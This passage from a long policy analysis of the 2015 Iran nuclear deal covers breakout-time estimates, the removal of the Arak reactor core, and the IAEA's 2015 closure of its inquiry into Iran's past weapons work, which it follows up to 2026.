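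If output is proportional to the number of machines, half as many machines need twice as long. With 5,060 IR-1s and 300 kg, Iran would need 4 × 65,000 ÷ 5,060, or about 51 weeks. The table applies the same method to the roughly 10,200 machines Iran was running before the deal.

| IR-1s in use | Starting with 1,800 kg or more | Starting with 300 kg |
|---|---|---|
| 10,200 | about 2.7 months | about 5.9 months |
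| 5,060 | about 5.5 months | about 11.8 months |

Either limit alone would roughly double the breakout time, and both together would multiply it by about four. The results for before and after the deal match the official estimates well. Kerry's estimate of nine months is longer than the table's 5.9 months for a smaller stockpile alone, perhaps because Iran was also removing working centrifuges by then.

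Each working centrifuge that Iran removed slightly lengthened its estimated breakout time. But reducing its stock of enriched uranium had little effect until the stock fell below about 1,800 kg, the amount needed for a quick start on one bomb. If Iran had shipped out half of its 12,640 kg, it would still have had more than three times that amount. The other parties therefore needed Iran to give up almost all of its stock.

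The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) objected that Iran would keep enriching uranium, so its stockpile would stay small only if it kept diluting or exporting the material. David Albright of the Institute for Science and International Security expected a breakout to start with Iran faking delays in diluting or exporting it.

The objection was sound, but such a delay would have shortened the breakout time slowly. During the interim deal, Iran produced about 250 kg of enriched gas a month with roughly twice the number of centrifuges that the 2015 deal permitted. At half that rate, it would have needed about a year to increase its stock from 300 kg to 1,800 kg. Inspectors would have seen the stock pass the limit within weeks, and the other parties could have acted long before the year was over.

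### What critics disputed

Alan Kuperman, a professor at the University of Texas, argued in July 2015 that the real breakout time under the deal would be about three months. In the Belfer Center's *Misleading Spin on Centrifuges*, he accepted that the administration's assumptions led to a year but disputed the assumptions themselves:

- He thought Iran could build a bomb with 13 kg of weapons-grade uranium instead of 27 kg, which cut the estimate from twelve months to six.
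- He expected Iran to turn some of its near-20% oxide back into gas, which cut it to four.
- He expected Iran to reinstall its stored centrifuges, beginning with the 1,000 or so IR-2m machines, which cut it to three.

Iran's later steps resolved the oxide issue. By 16 January 2016, Iran had shipped out the near-20% material, diluted it or made it into reactor fuel. All the fuel for the Tehran reactor had been inside a running reactor, which makes it highly radioactive and much harder to reuse. With Kuperman's other changes but without the oxide, the estimate would be between four and a half and five months.

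Experienced weapon designers have used less than 25 kg, which gives Kuperman's lower figure some support. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) replied that a country building its first bomb would probably need 25 kg or more, because it would waste some in manufacturing. Kuperman's comparison was also inconsistent, because he used 13 kg to calculate breakout time after the deal but compared the result with an official pre-deal estimate that assumed 25 kg. If 13 kg was enough, Iran's breakout time before the deal was also only about half as long as that estimate, and the deal still lengthened it several times over.

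The objection to storing the centrifuges was better. Most of the machines were intact in a hall beside the ones still in use, although officials described Iran as "dismantling" them. Albright told the Senate that Iran might reinstall about 1,000 IR-2m machines and some IR-1s within several months, fast enough to bring the breakout time well below a year. Salehi later claimed that Iran could restore its old capacity in 45 days, according to the Belfer Center's *Iran's Breakout Time Drops Below Administration Benchmarks*.

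The Brookings commentary countered that Iran had installed only about 11,000 centrifuges in two years of rapid expansion, and that inspectors would quickly notice an attempt to reinstall 13,000. It also opposed destroying the surplus IR-1s, because Iran would then have asked for factories to make replacements, and their legitimate output would have made secret production harder to detect. This was a good reason to keep the IR-1s, but Iran could not use the IR-2m machines as spares for its working cascades, so the six powers could have pressed for the IR-2ms' destruction without creating the same problem.

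Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA inspections, and Simon Henderson of the Washington Institute for Near East Policy estimated eight months, a figure between Kuperman's and the government's. Business Insider reported in *There's another huge potential problem with the coming Iran deal* that they thought the administration might have misjudged the IR-1's efficiency and overlooked the 1,044 machines at Fordow. The U.S. government had better evidence on efficiency than most outsiders because, according to the Arms Control Association, it had its own cascade of IR-1s on which to test its assumptions.

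In January 2019, before Iran began exceeding the deal's limits, the US director of national intelligence, Dan Coats, still put the breakout time at about a year. Officials had claimed that figure only for the deal's first decade, after which Iran could gradually install better centrifuges. When Iran's confidential plan for those later years leaked in 2016, the Institute for Science and International Security (2016) estimated that breakout time would fall to four months by the thirteenth year.

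## Disabling the core of the Arak reactor

To block the plutonium route to a bomb, Iran also had to remove the core vessel from its unfinished reactor at Arak and make the vessel unusable. This step was first on the IAEA's list, and Iran could not reverse it by reconnecting pipes or bringing machines back from storage.

### What the reactor would have produced

Iran began building the reactor in 2004 and said it was for research and medical isotopes. It would have run on natural uranium and produced 40 megawatts of heat. In such a reactor, splitting uranium-235 atoms release neutrons, some of which keep the reaction going. Uranium-238 absorbs almost all the others and turns into plutonium-239, leaving few to make isotopes (Ahmad, von Hippel and two Princeton colleagues, *A Win-Win Solution for Iran's Arak Reactor*, written before the deal). India, Israel and Pakistan have made plutonium for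 weapons in reactors of this basic type.

Iran had not published the full design, so estimates of the reactor's annual plutonium output varied. Arms Control Wonk's *The IR-40 and Diplomacy* (2013) gave 5 to 10 kg, and *A Conversion Proposal for Iran's IR-40 Reactor with Reduced Plutonium Production* (Ahmad and Glaser, 2015) gave 7 to 9 kg. Hickey (2021) estimated 11 kg, and the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International 8 to 12 kg. A bomb needs about 8 kg, so most of these estimates amount to roughly one bomb's worth a year. Ahmad and colleagues calculated that after three and a half years of normal operation, the fuel on the site could contain up to 50 kg of plutonium.

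Salehi, Iran's atomic energy chief, argued in 2019 that the reactor's plutonium would not suit weapons because it would contain too much of isotopes such as plutonium-240. Fuel left in the reactor for three and a half years would contain plutonium with 21% plutonium-240, compared with less than 7% in weapons-grade material. But operators can remove the fuel earlier, when its plutonium contains less plutonium-240. The US Department of Energy has also concluded that a simple bomb made with the lower-grade material would reliably yield at least about a kiloton.

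Iran would still have needed a reprocessing plant to extract the plutonium, and there was no public evidence that it had one. Its power reactor at Bushehr would contain far more plutonium than Arak, but Russia had agreed to take back Bushehr's spent fuel. Iran had no such arrangement for Arak.

The six powers wanted Iran to scrap the Arak reactor and accept one cooled with ordinary water, which the Europeans had first offered in 2005. Iran refused, but Salehi said in February 2014 that it could change the design so that the reactor made less plutonium. The JCPOA followed this approach, under which Iran would keep the reactor and replace its core.

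### Removing the vessel and storing the fuel

The core vessel, or calandria, holds the channels into which operators load the fuel. Paragraph 3 of *Annex I*, agreed by the E3/EU+3 and Iran, required Iran to remove the existing calandria, keep it in the country, and fill its openings with concrete so that the IAEA could verify that it was unusable. Inspectors could check this directly because fuel cannot go into a blocked channel.

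Iran left this step until the last week. On 13 January 2016 John Kerry said that Iran's foreign minister had told him the calandria was out and that Iran would fill it with concrete "in the next hours", according to Al-Monitor's *Implementation day very soon* (2016). The next day Behrouz Kamalvandi, the spokesman for Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that inspectors would be at Arak that evening. Two days later, the IAEA confirmed that the calandria was "not usable for a future nuclear application".

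The parties also restricted the fuel Iran would need to run a reactor of the old design. The IAEA verified that Iran had stopped making this natural-uranium fuel and had modified the production line at Esfahan so it could not make more. Iran had also stored its existing fuel pellets and assemblies under continuous monitoring. Under Annex I, Iran would convert or exchange them for natural uranium only when the new reactor was working, so any delay in rebuilding the reactor left the old fuel in the country.

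The last part of the step limited Iran's stock of heavy water to 130 tonnes. In Annex I, the parties estimated that Iran needed this much, and that it would need 90 tonnes once the new reactor was running. The new reactor itself would need only 60 to 70 tonnes, so the limit left Iran enough to operate it but restricted what Iran could save for another reactor. Iran had also promised to build no more heavy-water reactors for 15 years.

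Iran was to offer any surplus heavy water for sale abroad. It sold 32 tonnes to the United States in 2016 for about $8.6 million and about 38 tonnes to Russia, according to Nuclear Engineering International. By late 2019 its stock was slightly over the limit, at 131.5 tonnes.

### The promised redesign

Iran received only the general sanctions relief for most of its nuclear steps, but it was also promised help building a better research reactor in return for the Arak step. The table compares the two designs, using figures from Annex I, Hickey, and Ahmad and colleagues.

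| | Original design | Agreed redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Heat output | 40 megawatts | No more than 20 megawatts |
| Fuel | Natural uranium (0.7% uranium-235) | Uranium enriched to no more than 3.67% |
| Uranium dioxide in a full core | About 10 tonnes | About 350 kg |
| Core height | 3.4 m | 1.1 m |
| Core diameter | 3.4 m | 2.4 m |

Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. At 3.67% enrichment there are only about 26, so uranium-238 absorbs fewer neutrons and less of it becomes plutonium. Halving the reactor's power reduces plutonium production further.

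The negotiators expected the fuel to contain about 850 g of plutonium-239 after a 250-day operating cycle, about 78% of its total plutonium. The total would therefore be about 1.1 kg per cycle, close to the 1.2 kg a year that Hickey reports. At 1.2 kg a year, Iran would need nearly seven years to accumulate 8 kg. Iran had also promised to send all the reactor's spent fuel abroad for the reactor's lifetime.

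Ahmad and colleagues had proposed the simpler change of keeping the vessel, switching to enriched fuel and running the reactor at lower power. China and Algeria had settled a similar dispute in 1991, when China told the United States that the reactor it was building in Algeria would use enriched fuel and run at 15 megawatts. But Iran could have reversed the change at Arak by loading natural uranium and returning to full power. The researchers estimated that Iran would then need at least a year to obtain enough plutonium for a weapon, and that inspectors would quickly notice.

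The JCPOA's redesign was harder to reverse. Based on the dimensions in the table, the new core would have about a sixth of the volume of the original, so Iran could not have returned to the original core without replacing the vessel again.

The parties put their promises of help in writing before Iran removed anything. On Adoption Day, China, the United States and Iran issued a first declaration, the *Joint Statement of Intent Concerning the Arak Heavy Water Reactor Research Reactor* (2015). Annex V also provided for an official document, due before Implementation Day, defining what each of the other parties would do. The foreign ministers of Iran and the six powers and the EU's foreign policy chief signed this document on 13, 17 and 18 November, according to The Japan Times' *World powers help Iran redesign reactor part nuclear deal* (2015).

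Iran would own the reactor and manage the project. The other parties would help it finish the design, buy equipment and license the reactor. An international partnership including Iran would make the first load of fuel abroad. The Joint Commission would aim to review the final design within three months, and Iran could open a dispute if the review took longer.

These promises were less specific than Iran's. Annex I set no completion date or budget for the reactor, and the other parties agreed only to explore "relevant funding contributions" and to help as far as their national laws allowed. Iran had to give up the old vessel before it received the main sanctions relief, while the new reactor would take years and depend on governments that might change their minds.

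### What Iran built

Iran continued the redesign after the United States left the deal in 2018. It began testing the cooling circuits without fuel in March 2021, and by 2023 it had made dummy fuel assemblies for the new core, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The magazine gives the new reactor's power as 40 megawatts, twice the limit in Annex I, but this may be the figure for the old design.

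The reactor was first expected to start in 2023 or 2024, but in June 2025 Iran still had no working replacement for the vessel it had removed nearly ten years earlier. Iran had by then told the IAEA that the reactor would start in 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *Israeli strikes hit Iranian reactor being built, nearby plant, IAEA says* (2025).

### The concrete and the spare tubes

Opponents of the deal in Iran said the government had poured concrete into the reactor itself. A picture circulated that appeared to show the reactor pit, the cavity that holds the calandria, full of concrete. In January 2019 Salehi said on Iranian television that the picture was fake, and EA WorldView reports that he blamed the government's critics for it.

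Salehi said that workers had filled the tubes of the calandria they had removed, and that concrete in the pit would have ruined the reactor. He said that Iran had secretly bought a matching set of tubes, three or four metres long, and that he had told only Khamenei. Iran kept quiet about them during the negotiations, he said, because the other side would have wanted those filled too. MEMRI's *Iran's Nuclear Chief Salehi* (2019) contains a translation of the interview.

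Some critics abroad took Salehi's remarks as proof that Iran had never disabled the core. The Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs' *Iranian official admits lying about filling Arak plutonium reactor with cement* makes this argument, although it accepts that concrete blocked the narrow tubes. Annex I required Iran to block these tubes. Salehi denied that there was concrete in the pit, but the deal had never required any there. His account of the calandria agrees with the IAEA's.

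The spare tubes are more serious. Annex I covers the "existing calandria" and does not mention spare parts, so owning the tubes did not clearly violate the text. But concealing them was hard to reconcile with the good faith that the parties had promised in the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. If the tubes came from abroad, the seller may also have violated the UN restrictions on nuclear trade with Iran.

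Iran had to declare its centrifuge parts, and a similar rule for reactor parts would have taken little effort. Inspectors might still have missed hidden tubes, but Salehi's statement would then have amounted to admitting that Iran had made a false declaration.

### Could Iran have gone back?

According to Radio Farda's *Nuclear Chief Says Iran Hid Information About Heavy Water Reactor* (2019), Salehi claimed that the spare tubes would let Iran "quickly revert to the previous position". He had reason to exaggerate, because he was defending himself against the charge of letting foreigners destroy a national achievement.

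Besides the tubes, Iran would have needed to build another large vessel to hold them, restore the old fuel line and make up to 10 tonnes of fuel. Inspectors were monitoring the stored fuel and would probably have seen much of this work. Iran would then have had to run the reactor for months and reprocess the spent fuel to get plutonium for a bomb.

In December 2020, Iran's parliament passed a law requiring a return to the old design, but the atomic energy organisation did not carry it out. Kamalvandi said its experts considered the redesigned reactor more efficient for research, and that Iran would have to build one like the original "from scratch in another location". By then Iran was already exceeding the deal's enrichment limits, but Hickey found that it had done no work to restore the old reactor.

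This is evidence that the step was durable, but it does not prove that Iran was unable to reverse it. Iran may have found enrichment more useful, since it could raise or lower enrichment levels as negotiations changed and had no known reprocessing plant. The redesign probably also discouraged reversal, because Iran had more to lose by going back as it put more work into the new reactor.

The destruction of the vessel was therefore irreversible, but Iran could still have built another plutonium-producing reactor. This would probably have taken years, since Iran had been working on the first one since 2004 and had still not finished it when the talks froze construction in 2013.

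### The strikes of 2025 and 2026

On 19 June 2025 Israel bombed the reactor, which Iran had renamed Khondab. It was still under construction and contained no nuclear material, so the IAEA expected no release of radiation, according to its *Update on Developments in Iran* (2025). The strikes also damaged the nearby heavy-water plant. The Israeli military said it had aimed at the reactor's core seal, which it called "a key component in plutonium production", according to Dawn.

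That description fits the old design much better than the new one. Israel could still argue that Iran might not send the spent fuel abroad as promised now that the deal had collapsed. Even if Iran kept the fuel, the redesigned reactor would have needed years to make enough plutonium for one weapon.

Israel struck the heavy-water plant again on 27 March 2026, saying that Iran had tried to rebuild it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Key Iranian heavy water plant offline after IDF strike* (2026). Al Arabiya's *Iran's heavy water production plant no longer operational, IAEA says* (2026) reported that the IAEA had concluded the plant was severely damaged and no longer operational. It was unclear whether the strike had also hit the reactor.

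In November 2026 Iran was still keeping inspectors out of every nuclear site bombed in June 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors therefore haven't been able to examine the damage to the reactor or see whether Iran has started to repair it.

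## Closing the file on past weapons work

From 2002, the IAEA grew concerned that organisations linked to Iran's military had worked on a nuclear warhead. It called this issue the "possible military dimensions" of Iran's nuclear programme. Iran denied ever having sought a weapon. The IAEA's Board of Governors closed the matter on 15 December 2015, a month before the main sanctions relief, although Iran had left many of the IAEA's questions unanswered.

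### The twelve topics

In November 2011 the IAEA set out its evidence under twelve headings, most of which concern the parts of an implosion bomb (IAEA 2011). In such a weapon, conventional explosive surrounds a core of highly enriched uranium metal. Detonators set off the explosive at many points at once, and the blast squeezes the core evenly until it is dense enough for a growing chain reaction. A small device at the centre releases a burst of neutrons to start the reaction.

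| Topic | What the IAEA reported in 2011 |
|---|---|
| 1. Management | A military-linked programme, the AMAD Plan, under Mohsen Fakhrizadeh |
| 2. Procurement | Attempts to buy high-speed switches, cameras and neutron sources, some through front companies |
| 3. Nuclear material | A project to supply uranium for a secret enrichment programme |
| 4. Bomb components | A 15-page document from a smuggling network on making hemispheres of enriched uranium metal |
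| 5. Detonators | Fast detonators that Iran could fire within about a microsecond of each other |
| 6. Setting off the explosive | A system for igniting a charge at many points, with at least one large test in 2003 |
| 7. Hydrodynamic experiments | A chamber at the Parchin military complex, built to contain blasts of up to 70 kg of explosive |
| 8. Computer modelling | Calculations in 2008 and 2009 of how a bomb core would behave and how large the explosion would be |
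| 9. Neutron initiator | Work on capsules that would release neutrons at the centre of the core |
| 10. Preparing a test | Trials of firing equipment over the long distance to a deep shaft |
| 11. Fitting a missile | At least 14 designs for putting a new spherical payload into the Shahab 3 missile |
| 12. Fuzing and firing | A system to explode the payload in the air or on impact |

Hydrodynamic experiments test an implosion design without a nuclear explosion. Engineers replace the uranium core with another dense metal, such as tungsten, and use high-speed instruments to see whether the blast compresses it evenly.

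Much of the evidence came from more than a thousand pages of documents that one government had given the IAEA. More than ten other governments supplied information, and the inspectors interviewed a member of the smuggling network and a foreign explosives expert who had worked in Iran. The IAEA judged the information to be "overall, credible".

Iran had responded to the documents in 2008 with a 117-page reply. It confirmed some of the names and places but called the documents forged. At a meeting in Tehran that May, Iranian officials nevertheless agreed that the missile payload work would amount to a nuclear weapons programme if the information were true.

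The IAEA understood the period before the end of 2003 much better than the years after. Several governments told it that senior Iranian officials had abruptly stopped the AMAD Plan in late 2003. The plan's staff then recorded what they had achieved, and cleaned or disposed of equipment and workplaces. Some of the work seemed to have resumed later under other organisations.

### A timetable for answers

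Iran and the IAEA held ten rounds of talks between January 2012 and May 2013 without even agreeing on how to approach the questions. In November 2013 they tried a new framework, under which Iran accepted 18 practical measures. Iran carried out all 15 that concerned its declared nuclear programme. It had completed only one of the three on possible weapons work by July 2015, according to the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015).

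On the day the parties concluded the JCPOA, Salehi and Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's director general, signed a separate schedule. The IAEA's *Road-map for the Clarification of Past and Present Outstanding Issues* (2015) gives the deadlines in the table, and the final assessment gives the dates when the two sides acted.

| Step | Deadline in 2015 | Done |
|---|---|---|
| Iran submits written explanations and documents | 15 August | 15 August |
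| The IAEA reviews them and sends questions | 15 September | 8 September |
| Experts meet, and inspectors visit sites | 15 October | 15 October |
| The director general gives the Board a final assessment | 15 December | 2 December |

Both sides met every deadline, but the road-map set no standard for an acceptable answer. Iran could submit a false or incomplete explanation and still complete the step on time.

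### Who took the samples at Parchin?

The road-map referred to a separate, confidential arrangement for Parchin, the site of the suspected explosives chamber. Iran had let inspectors into the complex twice in 2005, before they knew about the building thought to house the chamber. They asked to see that building in February 2012. Satellite images then showed that Iran had shrouded the building, replaced or repaired its outer walls, demolished five other structures nearby and scraped the ground over a wide area.

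In August 2015 the Associated Press published *Text of draft agreement between IAEA, Iran* (2015), a journalist's transcription of a draft of the Parchin arrangement. Under the draft, Iran would provide photographs, videos and environmental samples, including seven samples from inside the building. Yukiya Amano, the IAEA's director general, would then visit "as a courtesy by Iran". Opponents of the deal concluded that Iran would be inspecting itself. Amano called this a misrepresentation in his *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano on AP Report on Parchin* (2015), but said he was legally bound to keep the arrangement confidential.

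Inspectors usually take samples by wiping walls, floors and drains with small squares of cloth, which are then sealed in bags. Laboratories can detect a few billionths of a gram of nuclear material on the cloth. At Parchin the Iranians did the wiping, Amano confirmed on 21 September in *IAEA Director General's Remarks to the Press on Visit to Iran*. He said the IAEA had monitored the process and could vouch for the samples.

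In *Remarks by IAEA Deputy Director General Tero Varjoranta* (2015), the agency's head of safeguards divided the sampling procedure into twelve elements, from choosing where to sample to reporting the results, and said Iran had taken part in only one. He added that the IAEA had cooperated in this way with more than 40 states. According to the Associated Press' *UN agency* (2015), Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards, knew of no other case in which a country under investigation for possible weapons work had collected its own samples.

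The two sides described the inspectors' role differently. Kamalvandi, of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that Iranian experts had worked "in the absence of IAEA inspectors" (AFP, *Iran took samples for IAEA at suspect military site*, 2015). Amano spoke of monitoring and did not say that his staff had been present. The Institute for Science and International Security's *IAEA Visit to the Parchin Site* also concluded that inspectors had directed the work without being physically present.

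The inspectors' absence weakens one of the better defences of the arrangement. In *Environmental Sampling in Iran*, Rauf (2016), a former IAEA official, wrote that Iranian technicians could do the wiping without compromising the results. He even saw a reason for it, since inspectors' clothes can carry uranium traces from a previous job. But he assumed that inspectors would be there, watching the technicians directly. Cameras and location tracking were used instead, and outsiders had no way to judge how well they replaced direct observation.

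The samples did not support Iran's claim that the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives, as the laboratories found no trace of such chemicals. They did find two particles of processed natural uranium, too few to show that anyone had used nuclear material there. New satellite images also supported the earlier evidence that a large cylinder had stood at the site in the summer of 2000. The cylinder was gone when Amano entered the building on 20 September.

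The IAEA concluded that Iran's building work since 2012 had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify what had happened. Those three and a half years of work probably hindered the inspectors more than the choice of who took the swipe samples. Even perfect sampling might have missed the experiments, because tests with tungsten in place of uranium would have left no uranium to find.

### What the IAEA concluded in December 2015

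The table compares Iran's answers with the IAEA's final assessment on the topics where the two can be set side by side.

| Topic | Iran's answer | The IAEA's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Management | There was no coordinated weapons programme and no AMAD Plan within one | Before the end of 2003 Iran had an organisation suitable for coordinating weapons-related work |
| Bomb components | It did no metalwork specifically for nuclear devices, and would not discuss similar work for other purposes | No sign of work directly traceable to the smuggling network's documents |
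| Detonators | It developed them to prevent accidents, and later for the oil industry | They have features relevant to a nuclear device, but civilian and conventional military use is growing |
| Setting off the explosive | The system was for conventional weapons, and Iran never tried it in a hemisphere | It is relevant to a nuclear device and to a few other uses |
| Parchin | The building stored chemicals | The evidence does not support this |
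| Computer modelling | It never modelled a nuclear device, and would not discuss its conventional military modelling | Iran modelled a nuclear device before 2004 and between 2005 and 2009, though the work was incomplete |
| Neutron initiator | It did no work on sources of this kind | No firm conclusion, and one earlier piece of evidence was weaker than the IAEA had thought |

Some of Iran's explanations were poor. To support its claim that it had developed the detonators for safety, it gave the IAEA a list of five explosive accidents. The inspectors found that these did not match the dates of the detonator programme and were unrelated to it. Iran listed six more accidents in October 2015, at least one of which did not seem to involve a detonator.

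The IAEA had received no new information since 2011 on procurement, test preparations or fuzing. It confirmed that two workshops linked to the missile work existed and matched their descriptions in the documents. It found no sign of a secret fuel cycle beyond what Iran had already admitted. In 2011 inspectors had measured 19.8 kg less material from old uranium metal experiments than the 270.7 kg Iran declared, but in 2014 the IAEA decided the amount of uranium in question was within the margin of error.

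The IAEA concluded that Iran had done coordinated work relevant to a nuclear weapon before the end of 2003, and that some activities had continued afterwards. The work had not gone beyond feasibility studies, scientific studies and acquiring certain skills. The IAEA had "no credible indications" of such work after 2009.

Amano told the Board that the assessment gave "clear answers" to whether Iran had done weapons-related work and whether it was still doing it, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA adopts final assessment on Iranian nuclear program* (2015). That was fair, but the inspectors still did not know what had happened to the equipment. They had answered the first question largely without Iran's help, and in several places their findings contradicted its denials.

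### A completed process and a closed item

On 15 December the Board's 35 members adopted a resolution by consensus. In the IAEA's *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action implementation and verification and monitoring* (2015), they noted that Iran and the IAEA had carried out the road-map on schedule and that "this closes the Board's consideration of this item". They also "noted" the final assessment, without accepting or rejecting Iran's explanations. Twelve earlier Board resolutions on Iran, going back to 2003, would end once the IAEA had verified the nuclear steps required for Implementation Day.

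President Rouhani presented the vote as an acquittal. He said the IAEA and its Board had admitted that Iran had never deviated from its peaceful path, which was the opposite of what the inspectors had found about the years before 2004. The speaker of parliament, Ali Larijani, said instead that Iran had done some research and had every right to. The Iran Primer's *UN Closes File on Iran's Past Nuclear Work* (2015) includes both statements and the speech of the US delegate, Henry Ensher, who told the Board that the JCPOA itself called for the six powers to propose this resolution. The six powers had therefore committed in July to seek closure, before Iran had answered any questions under the road-map.

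Iran's answers made so little difference because of where the JCPOA's implementation plan placed this duty. The E3/EU+3 and Iran put it in paragraph 9 of Annex V, among the tasks for Adoption Day, and Iran finished its part of the road-map three days before that date. They left it out of paragraphs 15.1 to 15.11, which list the steps the IAEA had to verify before the main sanctions relief, so an evasive answer could embarrass Iran in December but not delay the relief in January. The text did not make the deal conditional on resolving the accusations, although AFP had reported in September that the deal could not go ahead until they were resolved.

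The drafters had a practical reason not to make sanctions relief depend on a full account of Iran's past weapons work. Nobody can confirm that a government has told the whole truth about work it did twelve years earlier, so any Board member who disliked the deal could have held up relief by asking another question.

### Khamenei's condition

Iran then made closing the file a condition for its own steps. On 21 October, three days after Adoption Day, Khamenei approved the deal in a letter to Rouhani (in English in The Iran Primer's *Khamenei Approves Nuclear Deal*). He ordered that work on the Arak reactor and the export of enriched uranium begin only after the IAEA had announced the end of its inquiry. Iran also first needed secure agreements, with sufficient guarantees, on the reactor's new design and the uranium exchange.

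The Iran Primer's translation refers to concluding "past and future issues", which would be an impossible condition. The Critical Threats Project (2015) translates the phrase as "past and present issues", which matches the road-map's wording and is almost certainly what Khamenei meant.

FDD (2015), Dubowitz's think tank, objected that Khamenei's letter changed the agreed timetable, under which Iran was to start both tasks after Adoption Day. The objection was weak because Annex V set no order or deadline for the steps, and Iran only postponed its own sanctions relief by waiting. Khamenei had not restricted the removal of centrifuges, which went ahead in the meantime.

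The letter put pressure on the other governments. If the Board had kept the inquiry open into the spring, Iran's uranium would have stayed in the country and its breakout time would have remained short. A government that cared most about the uranium had a strong reason to vote for closure, whatever it thought of Iran's answers. Iran shipped the uranium out within two weeks of the vote.

### The argument over the past

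Critics of the closure said that inspectors would lose their baseline, a reliable record of the people, places, equipment and material in the old programme. Without it, they would find it harder to recognise a revival. For example, if inspectors do not know where the missing cylinder from Parchin went, they cannot seal it or notice that someone has installed it in another building. The critics also thought Iran would learn that it could stall an inquiry until other governments lost interest.

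The Wisconsin Project's *Parchin* raised similar concerns about access, citing the sampling arrangement and Iran's apparent attempts to clean the site. Three Republican members of Congress, including Mike Pompeo, urged the administration to keep the nuclear sanctions in place for now.

Defenders replied that demanding a confession would have blocked the limits on Iran's current activities, which mattered more and which inspectors could check. Iran's leaders had for years denied ever wanting a bomb, and Khamenei had condemned such weapons on religious grounds. An admission would have badly hurt them at home and given foreign opponents a new argument against any deal. John Kerry added that the IAEA's findings agreed with what the United States had long believed, so Washington would have learned little about the main facts from a confession.

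Kerry and Ensher also said that closing the item would not stop the IAEA from investigating new evidence. They expected the Additional Protocol to make such an investigation easier.

### The archive and the undeclared sites

On 30 April 2018 Netanyahu presented documents that Israeli agents had taken from a warehouse in Tehran three months earlier. He said there were 55,000 pages and another 55,000 files on discs, including plans from the AMAD period for five warheads. Iran called the material fake. Eight days later President Trump took the United States out of the JCPOA.

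Most of the documents concerned work before 2004, and they broadly matched what the IAEA had reported in 2011 and 2015. The archive's existence also fitted earlier information that staff had stayed on to record their results. But the files gave inspectors far more detail than Iran ever had, and they showed that Iran had kept records of a programme whose existence it denied in the road-map talks.

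The inquiry paused from 2015 to 2018, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (2025). After reviewing its information in 2018 and 2019, the IAEA asked Iran about possible undeclared nuclear material at Lavisan-Shian, Marivan, Varamin and Turquzabad.

Two of the sites, Lavisan-Shian and Marivan, were already in the IAEA's old file on past weapons work. Lavisan-Shian had housed the military research centre from which the AMAD Plan grew, and Iran cleared the site in late 2003 and early 2004. The IAEA named Marivan in its 2015 assessment as the location of the large explosives test of 2003. Netanyahu publicly identified Turquzabad, a warehouse district in Tehran, in September 2018. Inspectors took samples there in 2019, and at Marivan and Varamin in 2020 after Iran had refused them access for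 months. They found particles of processed uranium at all three sites.

Between June 2020 and November 2024, the Board passed five resolutions calling on Iran to cooperate. In the last, it asked for a full assessment, which became the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*, the inspectors concluded that three of the four sites had been part of an undeclared, structured nuclear programme until the early 2000s, and that some of the work had used undeclared nuclear material. They had no credible indications that such a programme was still running.

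The inspectors also revised the record on neutron sources. The evidence had looked weak in 2015, and Iran had denied any work on them, but the inspectors now concluded that Iran had used undeclared uranium metal at Lavisan-Shian in 2003 to make such sources for small tests. They also found that Iran had kept nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment from the old programme at Turquzabad from 2009 until 2018, then moved it to an unknown location.

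On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. In the preamble to its resolution, the Board accused Iran of sanitising locations and of repeatedly failing to explain the uranium particles or the current location of the material and equipment (IAEA, 2025). Israel began its strikes the next day. Iran says the resolution paved the way for them, according to Iran Daily.

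### Was it right to close the file?

The critics were right that Iran had not told the truth in 2015. Their best evidence that this had practical consequences is the warehouse at Turquzabad, in Tehran, where the government was storing leftovers of the programme while its officials answered questions under the road-map. If Iran had accounted for those items properly that autumn, they could have been put under seal. By 2025 the IAEA could not say where they were. The UK government's *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2025) cited the unresolved questions as the reason inspectors could not give an assurance that Iran's nuclear programme was exclusively peaceful.

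Keeping the file open may not have produced better answers. Iran had given almost no answers in the years before 2015, and it gave few after 2019 despite the five resolutions. This supports the defenders' view that a demand for full disclosure would have ended the negotiations. But the comparison is imperfect, because Iran had much more to gain by talking in 2015, when it was offered its largest sanctions relief ever, than after the United States restored its sanctions in 2018. Nobody tested what Iran would have disclosed if the 2015 relief had depended on it.

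Kerry correctly predicted that the IAEA could still investigate. Inspectors got into three of the sites while Iran was applying the Additional Protocol. But much of the new information came from an Israeli intelligence operation, so it is unclear from this episode whether inspectors would have found the sites on their own.

The gaps in the record also did not prevent inspectors from verifying the JCPOA's main limits. They could measure Iran's declared uranium stock, for example, without knowing who had designed a detonator in 2002. Knowing about past weapons work matters more for estimating how quickly Iran could turn bomb material into a bomb, a step the JCPOA's breakout estimates did not include.

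On balance, the six powers were right not to make sanctions relief depend on a confession, but they could have asked for more than replies by a deadline. The road-map could have required Iran to present the Parchin cylinder, or show what had happened to it, and to declare all remaining material and equipment from the listed projects. Iran could still have described these items as part of conventional military research. Inspectors could have checked whether each item was where Iran said it was, and a later discovery like the one at Turquzabad would have shown that a specific declaration was false.

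The wording of the closure also caused trouble. In the *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General*, its reply to the 2025 assessment, Iran cited the 2015 final assessment and argued that the outstanding issues carried no proliferation risk. The Board had closed only its own "consideration of this item", which did not release Iran from its duty to declare nuclear material. The US delegate had said so at the time, but only in a speech. A sentence in the resolution stating that the IAEA could return to the same events if new evidence appeared would have left Iran less room to treat the matter as settled.

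## Certifying that the steps were done

Once the IAEA's Board had ended its inquiry into Iran's past weapons work, the main sanctions relief depended on one document, an IAEA report confirming that Iran had completed the required nuclear steps. The IAEA issued the report late on Saturday 16 January 2016 and sent it to the Board and the UN Security Council.

### Forty findings and one date

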